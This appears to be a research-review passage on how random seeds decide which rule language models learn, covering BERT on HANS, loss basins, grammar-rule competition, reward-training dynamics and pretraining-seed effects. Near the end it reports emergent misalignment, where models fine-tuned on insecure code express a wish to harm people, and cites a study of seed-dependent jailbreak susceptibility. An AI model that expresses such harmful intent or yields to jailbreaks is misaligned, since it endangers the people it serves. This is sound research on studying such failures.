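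Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the best run's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst run's. Jordan then split the test set in two and found that doing well on one half hardly predicted doing well on the other. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

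To separate real differences from luck, Jordan derives an estimate of how much the error rate would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of test data:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the error rate across runs on a test set of *n* items. The sum is the variance that would arise if mistakes on different items were independent, where ε here is the share of runs that get item *i* wrong. For the fully trained classifiers, the subtraction left almost nothing, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points. For networks that Jordan stopped after four passes, it was 0.52 points, so those runs did differ in quality.

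Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs for recognizing paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Luck therefore explains more than 90% of the variance for the smaller model but only about 14% for the larger one.

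The hundred copies were of the smaller model, for which seeds made little real difference on in-distribution data. On HANS, however, chance cannot explain the spread in scores. For swapped subjects and objects, scores on 1,000 pairs would have varied far less if the answers had been independent. The same calculation works for the other constructions, which also have 1,000 pairs each. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points for the false inferences in each construction.

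| Construction | Mean accuracy | Observed standard deviation | Most that sampling would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Passive | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Sampling could explain at most about 1% of the variance in the first four rows. Subtracting that share, as Jordan's formula requires, leaves the standard deviation for subject-object swap at 17 points. The observed figure for passives is too small and too heavily rounded to support a conclusion either way.

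Apart from the factor *n*/(*n* − 1), the variance left after Jordan's subtraction is the part that Zhou and colleagues attribute to items changing together. Their figures for the smaller BERT therefore imply that real differences between seeds are more than nine times as large on HANS as a whole as on MNLI. Both analyses find that seeds matter little for familiar data.

Jordan names shifted test data as an exception to the finding about noise. A thousand image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had a real standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on the usual validation images and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Jordan says the reason is unknown. HANS is also far from its models' training data, though its spread of 17 points on swapped sentences is much larger.

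The other exception is unstable training. Jordan's example is BERT-large, whose accuracy on MRPC could vary by more than 15 points. A BERT-large run may therefore do badly on a diagnostic set simply because its training went wrong, which makes results for the model, including those of D'Amour and colleagues, harder to interpret. Comparing only runs with equal held-out scores mostly solves this problem, since a failed run would usually score badly on MNLI too and be excluded.

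The calculation shows that the differences between the hundred copies would persist on new sentences from the same HANS templates. The differences might be smaller on swapped subjects and objects in natural text, where sentences are longer and the context often makes clear who did what to whom.

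## How a seed can decide between rules

The hundred copies of BERT differed in the order of their training examples and in a few random classifier weights, and the spread among them is too large to be luck. To explain how these differences could produce it, McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many equally low minima and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Researchers have since compared the weights of the finished copies directly. Others have found that chance can also matter when the data support competing rules or when training enlarges a small initial lead. Which of the two senses of "arbitrary" in premise 3 fits the outcome depends on the mechanism.

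### Averaging the weights of two models

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so it is possible to blend two models of the same design by averaging the lists position by position. Linear interpolation does this in any proportion α between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Every value of α gives a complete model whose loss can be measured without further training. If the loss stays low all the way from *A* to *B*, the two models lie in the same basin, and if it rises in between, there is a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that fine-tuned copies of BERT often lie in different basins, although earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network always share one.

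The height of a barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the corresponding blend of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{\alpha}\big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\big]$$

If both models have a loss of 0.40 and their average has a loss of 0.55, the barrier is at least 0.15 high. But this measure can miss a bump. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.40. It never exceeds 0.40, so the barrier height is zero, even though a ridge separates the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

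$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{\gamma,\beta}\,\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\gamma,\theta_\beta), \qquad \gamma,\beta \in [0,1]$$

In the example, the convexity gap is 0.08, the height of the ridge above the dips. The researchers measured the loss at intervals of one tenth, on 512 in-distribution examples. They then used the convexity gap as a distance for sorting models into clusters. Barrier height alone gave weaker clusters.

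### The clusters and their rules

They applied the method to three sets of BERT models. The first was the 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. For the second, they fine-tuned 100 copies to recognize duplicate questions using QQP, about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The third was 48 copies fine-tuned on CoLA, a corpus of sentences from linguistics papers, to tell acceptable sentences like "Betsy buttered the toast" from unacceptable ones like "Betsy buttered at the toast".

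Each set had a larger and a smaller cluster. On MNLI the smaller one contained 12 of the 100 copies, and on CoLA it was a single outlier. The table gives the average score of each cluster, where 1 is perfect. MNLI and HANS scores are accuracies, and the others are standard measures that also account for how common each label is. The last column is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

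| Test | In-distribution? | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | yes | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| HANS, false lexical overlap | no | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP | yes | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP (reordered questions) | no | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, same linguistics papers | yes | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA, other linguistics papers | no | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

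The 12 MNLI copies behave much like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They accept almost any hypothesis made of words from the premise. The other 88 do somewhat better on these hypotheses, but they tend to follow the constituent heuristic. Copies that avoid this error tend to be in the bag-of-words cluster, and Juneja and colleagues conjecture that they avoid it because they failed to learn the grammar needed to make it, not because they learned a better rule. If so, the seed determined which of two unintended rules a copy leaned towards.

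Cluster membership explains only about 29% of the variance in HANS scores on false lexical overlap, as calculated from the cluster sizes, means and standard deviations. Almost all the rest is variation within the larger cluster. A copy's position is more informative than its membership, because copies near the boundary of the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one. Two basins with one rule each is therefore too simple a description, even for this set of models.

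The clusters may differ just in quality rather than in their rules, because their in-distribution scores differ too. On MNLI the gap is half a percentage point, and by the figures above even the best of the 12 bag-of-words copies scored slightly below the average of the others. Choosing the copy with the best MNLI score out of all hundred would therefore have avoided that cluster. On QQP, in-distribution scores separate the clusters far more clearly than scores on reordered questions do, and Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture how those clusters differ. They also measured in-distribution scores on the same validation sets they used for clustering, which makes the relationship between those scores and the clusters harder to interpret.

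On MNLI, though, general quality can't be the whole explanation. Copies that resist the constituent heuristic tend to have lower MNLI scores, but if they were simply better models, they should have higher ones. The CoLA outlier is a clearer case, since it matched the other copies on familiar sources and beat all of them on new ones. Its training differed from theirs only in the order of the examples. But one model out of 48 shows only that such an outcome is possible, and gives little evidence of how often to expect it.

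### Whether more training would help

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to see whether those in the worse basin just needed more time. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but models closer to the middle of either cluster moved further towards its center, so their membership became more fixed. The seed therefore has most of its influence early in training, which is why the researchers suggest that a model's final heuristic might be predictable before training ends.

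Their description of the basins as a "trap" could mislead, because a barrier on the straight line between two models does not mean that barriers surround either one. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between copies from the two MNLI groups along which the MNLI loss hardly changed, although the loss on false lexical overlap rose to a peak on the way. A training run could in principle follow such a path, but training doesn't push it that way because the training loss doesn't fall along the path.

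*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) locates the difference inside the network. BERT passes text through 12 layers. The study used a technique called stitching to join the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, without any adjustment. If the two copies encode text in compatible ways, the hybrid should still work. The study used the ten copies out of a hundred that did best on false lexical overlap and the ten that did worst. Hybrids of two copies from the same group lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, wherever the join was. Hybrids of copies from different groups also did well when the join came early, but lost significant accuracy when it fell in roughly the last quarter of the layers.

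The best and worst copies seem to share most of their processing and to differ mainly near the end, in how they use the earlier layers' output. The test revealed this with ordinary MNLI pairs, without any HANS sentences. But it left out the 80 copies in between, which matter because the split between the two basins doesn't account for most of the variance.

### How far the basins depend on the procedure

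The random weights of the new classifier matter because the first updates in ordinary fine-tuning change BERT while the classifier is still untrained. Juneja and colleagues also tried training the classifier alone before letting the rest of the network change. With everything else frozen, the loss has a single lowest region, so all runs should begin the main part of fine-tuning from about the same place. The convexity gaps shrank and the clear clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. HANS scores shifted only slightly, so ending up in the same basin did not bring the copies much closer to the intended rule.

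Clusters were also missing in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. RoBERTa did much better on false lexical overlap, though the barriers between copies were about as high as before. Longer pretraining may explain the improvement, but RoBERTa's training differed in other ways too. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies how small perturbations change the course of training, found that more pretraining does not necessarily make fine-tuning more stable, either in BERT or in OLMo, a larger and more modern language model. In its BERT experiments, copies separated by higher barriers also differed more in their internal representations, which suggests that barriers reflect real differences in what models compute.

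Shared pretraining still keeps models closer together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for averaging models, reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint have much stronger linear connectivity than models trained independently. The separate basins among the MNLI copies are an exception, and fine-tuned models probably end up far apart less often than this case suggests.

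The choice of basin among the hundred copies can reasonably be called arbitrary, in that it changed with the seed. But the odds were about seven to one in favor of the larger basin, and a small change to the training procedure removed the choice, so the designer can change those odds.

### Two grammar rules in competition

The MNLI experiments did not control how strongly the data supported each rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) did, using an artificial language that resembles a small part of English. Its main task is to turn a statement into a question. McCoy, Frank and Linzen had earlier used the same task while varying the design of the network, but Qin et al. varied the training data instead.

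In those experiments, the two candidate rules for turning a statement into a question are to move the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or to move the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The two rules give the same answer for all the training questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", for example, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary. A test set of statements like the first example separates the rules, because a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

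The training data also contain statements that the model only has to copy. These can include center-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause as "who doesn't sing" does. Such statements don't show the model how to form a question from a sentence like this, but they may still affect the rule it learns. When a clause separates a subject from its verb, a model can't reliably predict the verb from neighboring words alone, so tracking the sentence's structure becomes useful. In right-branching statements, where extra clauses come at the end, neighboring words are usually enough.

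Qin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with 50 seeds for each version of the data. Every run reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the kind seen in training. All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the data contained no center-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favored it when all the copied statements were center-embedded. The examples that made the difference came from the copying task, so a designer who checked only the question examples would have seen no difference between the two data sets.

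A model can fail to learn the hierarchical rule without learning the linear one. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching and 1% were center-embedded, runs consistently scored 0%, as the linear rule predicts. When all of them were right-branching, scores settled near 25%, about the level of random guessing, so those models followed neither rule. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise center-embedded set made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

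Seeds mattered most in mixtures. With 10% right-branching statements, for example, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule, and others did not settle. To measure this instability, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and averaged the absolute change in its score from one test to the next. A run that swings between 20% and 80% at every test would have a value of 0.6, while a settled run would be close to zero. Across all the mixtures, the most stable runs ended at 0% or 100%, and runs that ended in between were usually still oscillating.

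The final rule of an unsettled run depends on when training stops as well as on the seed. On the original data for this task, all runs fell to 0% on the test set at about the time their training loss stopped improving. Many later climbed towards the hierarchical rule, often with large swings, and for some seeds the swings continued even as the updates became smaller. Scores on familiar questions stayed steady throughout. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this in BERT's HANS scores.

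The variety of the data had a similar effect to the mixture. Qin and colleagues used only center-embedded statements for copying and changed the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, models memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to sentences built like those they had seen. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable and the result varied with the seed. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the general rule.

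The outcome varies by chance only in the middle ranges. Where 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, every seed led to the same wrong rule, and anyone who knew the mixture could have predicted it. That failure is arbitrary only in the sense that it is unrelated to the designer's intention. The distinction may be little comfort to an engineer who can't inspect every sentence in a large data set, since a difference of 1% in a secondary task was enough to change the result.

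The experiment differs greatly from fine-tuning BERT, because its networks have at most six layers, a vocabulary of 72 words, and no pretraining. The results also differ, since most of the hundred copies of BERT had intermediate scores on false lexical overlap and no group scored near 100%. The copies with intermediate scores could be runs that stopped between two rules, but nobody has followed them through training to check.

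Two rules can also share parts of the same network. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) cut fine-tuned models down to smaller subnetworks. Some of these scored alike on MNLI but differed on HANS, much as copies with different seeds do. The subnetworks that generalized better often included the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most in the subnetworks that followed a heuristic. Learning the better rule may thus involve adding to the components that implement the heuristic. That would fit with the study's finding that HANS scores rose mostly after MNLI scores had levelled off.

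### How training can enlarge a small lead

Competition between rules does not by itself explain why a slight advantage at the start should grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze an idealized model of training by reward in which it does. A policy here is a fixed way of responding to prompts, and the system is a mixture of *N* policies. It responds according to policy *i* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*, and training can change these weights but not the policies themselves. Each weight depends on an adjustable number η through the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and their sum equal to one:

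$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If policy *i* earns an average reward of *r<sub>i</sub>*, the system as a whole earns *R̄*, the sum of all the products *w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>*. Training moves each η in the direction that increases *R̄*, which gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

A policy gains if it earns more than the current average and loses if it earns less. The factor *w<sub>i</sub>* in front means that it gains faster if it already has more weight. Proposition 2.1 states two consequences, on the assumption that the rewards are not all equal:

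1. **Concentration.** The weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero.
2. **Amplification.** If policies *i* and *j* both earn the maximum and *i* starts with more weight, the ratio *w<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>j</sub>* increases throughout training.

Suppose three policies start with weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.50, so the η of the first policy initially grows at a rate of 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.15, and that of the second at 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. The logarithm of the ratio between their weights equals the difference between their η values, so it initially grows at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Training therefore favors the policy that started ahead, even though both earn the same reward.

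Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how tied policies eventually divide the weight in general, but the equations can be solved further for these three policies. The changes in η always add up to zero, so as the η of the useless policy falls without limit, the others must rise. The proof of the proposition also shows that the difference between *e*<sup>−η</sup> for the two good policies never changes. Together these facts imply that the leader's weight eventually approaches one. The table shows the weights over time, in units where the initial growth rate is 0.05.

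| Time (approximate) | Leading good policy | Other good policy | Useless policy | Ratio of the good policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| 52 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 1,100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 17.7 |

The system earns most of the reward early, but the leading policy becomes dominant much later. By time 52, the system earns 99% of the maximum reward but still follows the other good policy about one time in five. If training stopped there, the system would mix two rules. Further training would barely increase the reward but would keep changing how the system behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

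A lead can also outweigh a small difference in reward. In the library example, Rule B was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than Rule A. If the leading policy earns 0.998 instead of 1, its lead still grows at first, at a rate of about 0.0495. Concentration guarantees that the better policy eventually wins, but by these equations it does not catch up until about 8,300 units of time, which may be long after any real training run has finished.

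Earlier theory includes both the result about concentration and an example of such a delay. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner that chose among three actions with starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the learner first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

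It is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks. A real network's policies change while training adjusts their weights, and the network learns from a limited number of examples, which adds noise that the equations leave out. The hundred copies of BERT learned from labels, not rewards, and no one has shown that amplification caused their differences. The effect also depends on the update method. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under natural gradient ascent, which corrects for the way the softmax turns η into weights, tied policies keep their original ratio, so the initial lead would remain at 1.5 to 1.

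In this model, the starting weights determine the outcome. Whether the outcome can still be called arbitrary depends on where the winning rule's initial lead came from. If it came from the random weights of a classifier, another seed could have reversed it. If it came from pretraining on text in which requests usually end in a question mark, every fine-tuning run would begin with the same lead and arrive at the same rule. The same process can therefore produce either a failure that depends on the seed or one that all the runs share. Yang and Park's work suggests that the pretraining seed may also be a source of such leads.

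### Near ties

On this evidence, seeds matter most when the data and the inductive bias favor two rules almost equally. In the question experiment, chance decided between the rules when the data was mixed, but had little effect when one kind of statement dominated. In the mixture model, a lead of 0.30 to 0.20 persists because the rewards are equal or almost equal; a large difference in reward would soon have overcome it. The basins fit this pattern less well because the two clusters' MNLI scores differ slightly, but a difference of half a percentage point is only weak pressure against the worse cluster.

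Premise 3 of the argument can therefore claim only that the seed influences the choice between rules that fit the data and that the rest of the training procedure favors about equally. A small change in the data or the training method can remove that influence without making the model any more likely to learn the intended rule. The hundred copies of BERT may have been close to a tie between rules on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and far from one on passives, where every copy failed. But nobody has measured how strongly MNLI and BERT's pretraining favored each rule for each construction, so the only evidence of a near tie so far is the disagreement between copies that the near tie is supposed to explain.

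## Whether newer language models still diverge

Premise 4 extends the BERT result to larger and newer models. The hundred BERT copies can't support that extension, partly because BERT is an older model and partly because all the copies started from the same pretraining run, so only the fine-tuning seed varied. Most later studies also varied only one seed, either for pretraining or for fine-tuning, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the other. A company that fine-tunes a released model can cheaply repeat the fine-tuning with a new seed, but it can't change the pretraining seed.

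### 278 pretrainings of one small model

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models on artificial text, using a recent design but only six layers. The text describes 5,175 numbered cities in statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two of them. The text doesn't include the cities' locations, so a model has to infer them from thousands of such relations.

The model is then fine-tuned on a new task. Given four cities, it must state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The in-distribution test uses new examples of this kind, while the out-of-distribution test combines cities from both groups in each example. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle.

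Random guessing would score 0.06 on this test, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park also pretrained some models on text that never relates the two groups of cities, and these scored at most 0.20 on the mixed questions. The researchers therefore count only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

The final pretraining losses of the 278 runs lay within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning, their scores on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On those questions, 216 runs scored at or below the threshold, and only 15 reached 0.30. The in-distribution test did little to predict these failures, since the median run scored 0.89 and many runs that failed on mixed questions scored as well on it as those that succeeded.

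Runs with lower pretraining loss generalized somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. To rule out loss as the explanation, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint where each one's held-out loss first reached a fixed value. Scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They correlated at 0.84 with the scores of the fully pretrained models, so most of the ranking was already settled at that checkpoint.

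A pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the text. Yang and Park took ten runs, combined the initial weights of each with the text order of every other, and pretrained all 90 combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other text orders, or how well its text order would do with other initial weights. A developer therefore couldn't rely on initial weights from a high-scoring run to score well again with new data. A run's outcome is arbitrary in both senses of premise 3, because it changes with the seed and is unrelated to what the designer wants.

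It is less clear that these runs learned different rules. A copy of BERT that scored 0% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects was consistently following a heuristic, whereas the worst of the 278 runs scored about as well as guessing. The scores alone don't show whether such runs measure angles on two maps that are rotated against each other, which would be a kind of rule, or simply fail.

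### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

To compare the two kinds of seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each. These seeds set only the order of the examples. The table shows the scores on mixed questions. The group names reflect how each model did in an earlier fine-tuning with a single seed.

| Group of the pretrained model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
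|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The fine-tuning seed determined success or failure only for the three boundary models, whose scores fell on both sides of the 0.205 threshold. Good models stayed above it and bad models stayed below it with every seed. The third boundary model had a median score of 0.129, so the single score that first placed it in that group was probably high by chance.

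The share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pre}} + \sigma^2_{\text{fine}}}$$

where the first variance is between pretrained models and the second is between fine-tunings of the same model. For this grid the share is 89.9%. But Yang and Park picked the seven models to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates the first variance. When they repeated the comparison with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the standard deviations were 0.036 and 0.021, and the share fell to 73.6%. That is the better estimate for a model that someone has not selected for its score. Even so, most randomly chosen models generalize badly, and a model near the bottom of the scale has little room to vary.

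Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in models with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. After the same safety training, refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between copies of a model from one pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

These results mean that whether a failure counts as seed-dependent or shared depends on which part of the training the tester repeats. Suppose the library fine-tunes one pretrained model twenty times, and every copy mishandles "Please renew my card". The library would reasonably call this a shared failure and blame its own messages, but twenty copies fine-tuned from another pretraining run of the same model might all have got it right.

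### Moving a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park suspected that the pretraining seed acts through the model's representation, the list of numbers the network computes for a piece of text at each layer. If a model has learned where the cities are, these numbers should contain something like a map.

To test whether a correct map is enough, they first ran a separate version of the experiment in which they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal numbers throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, the score stayed at 0.17, so the models needed the correct geometry and not just a consistent label for each city.

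In the main test, they copied a representation from one model to another. They took a poor model, the recipient, and trained it to reproduce the internal numbers of one of the three best models, the teacher, by adding this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\theta) = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>5</sub> is the representation of text *x* after the fifth layer. Yang and Park first trained the recipient with this term on ordinary pretraining text, which contained no examples of the new task, and then kept the term during fine-tuning. The scores of two recipients rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27.

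For comparison, they trained the same recipients to imitate the teacher's predictions instead of its internal numbers. The recipients' most likely next symbol then matched the teacher's in 83% to 84% of cases instead of 81%, but their score on mixed questions stayed at 0.07. So two models can produce nearly the same output and still differ in what they will learn from fine-tuning.

The transfer was only partly successful, since 0.28 is well below the teacher's score and far below 0.90. It also needed both stages. With ordinary fine-tuning after the first stage, one recipient reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13, and the other never exceeded 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to let a model with a poor map fit the examples by reshaping its representation, which would explain why in-distribution accuracy does not reveal the differences. Across the 278 runs, weights changed less in the runs that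 generalized better. When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the representation, poor models could no longer fit even the familiar examples well, and in-distribution accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86.

They also used 274 of the models, one at a time, as teachers for the same recipient. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with each teacher's own score under the penalty. But in a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not follow the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). A model's score after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable measure of how good its representation is.

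The main setting is synthetic, so Yang and Park repeated the transfer with Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on ordinary text. For each of several model sizes, Pythia has ten public pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. The fine-tuning text stated which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city belongs to. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country they live in. Yang and Park then tested the model on this question for the other 160, so it had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

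Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten runs with 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten with 410 million. Each run was fine-tuned only once, so these ranges include some chance variation from the fine-tuning seed. Transferring a strong run's representation to the weakest of the smaller models raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that only tied the model to its own earlier representation reached 0.26. At 410 million parameters, the transfer beat this control in 22 of 24 settings that used layers near the output. Representations from early layers gave little or no benefit.

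Yang and Park say it is unknown whether what they call the lottery also occurs in pretraining at larger scale. They also found no property of a representation that reliably predicts how well its model will fine-tune.

### Agreement about the next word

The reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed seems at first to point the other way. They studied pretraining seeds without any fine-tuning, in five Pythia runs at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. To compare two runs, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next word (strictly the next token, which can be part of a word):

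$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}$$

Here *c* is the text so far and *s* runs over all possible next words. The divergence is zero if the two models give every word the same probability. It is about 0.23 if one model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 60% and 40%. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in a sample of text.

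The runs went through four phases. Until about step 16 of pretraining, all of them gave every word roughly the same probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each word is, regardless of context, and their predictions became very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the context and their predictions moved sharply apart, even though each run's loss kept falling. After that the predictions slowly became more similar again, faster in larger models than in smaller ones, and the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

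The models in this study had at most 410 million parameters. If the trend with size continued, the largest current models would agree almost completely about ordinary text, but agreement was uneven even among the larger models tested. Runs converged on frequent words and function words such as "the", but much less on nouns and verbs. On rare words, they ended training further apart than they began. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to the rare and unfamiliar cases that diagnostic sets contain.

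Yang and Park's experiments give a more direct reason for caution because they used the same family of models. The 410-million-parameter runs should make more similar next-word predictions than the smaller runs, yet their scores after fine-tuning varied more. When Yang and Park trained a weak Pythia run to imitate a strong one, the two runs' next-word predictions came to match 92% to 96% of the time, but the weak run's score on the new questions hardly improved. Reconvergence in word prediction is therefore weak evidence against premise 4.

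### Fine-tuning seeds in models above seven billion parameters

Evidence on much larger models comes mostly from fine-tuning, with two or three seeds at a time. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* examined 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment more favorably when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than its death rate. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) and T5-11B (11 billion) on collections of instructions with good responses, using three seeds for each combination of model and data. They measured each bias with a score from −1 to 1 that compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one worded to trigger the bias.

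The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than the models' results on a standard knowledge test. Some biases hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original public releases of the two models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To find out where the biases came from, the researchers swapped the instruction data, so that each model also learned from the collection made for the other. They then grouped the fine-tuned models by pretraining and by instruction data, and compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 for pretraining and 0.028 for instruction data, so pretraining explained the pattern better, though even 0.104 indicates heavy overlap. Versions of Llama2-7B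 and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned on similar data showed the same pattern.

This supports the general idea that pretraining limits what fine-tuning can do. But comparing OLMo with T5 doesn't measure the effect of the pretraining seed, because the two models also differ in design and pretraining data. Two OLMo models pretrained with different seeds might have nearly the same biases.

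Other work studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in many unrelated situations. In the standard example, some models trained on code with security flaws later express a wish to harm people. This is closer to what alignment researchers worry about than a mistake about subjects and objects is.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds for each. They did the same with secure code for comparison. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the models trained on insecure code scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant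 gap.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant gap with either seed. By this count, emergent misalignment depended on the seed in three of the 12 models. The count is a little misleading, though, because a gap can be significant with one seed and not the other even if its size barely changes. The two seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave gaps 1.36 points apart, a larger difference than in any of the three inconsistent models. Seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models that had a significant gap with either seed. If each seed put the examples in the same order for every model, seed 200's order may have done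 more harm, but the same seed would give the larger gap in all five by chance about one time in 16.

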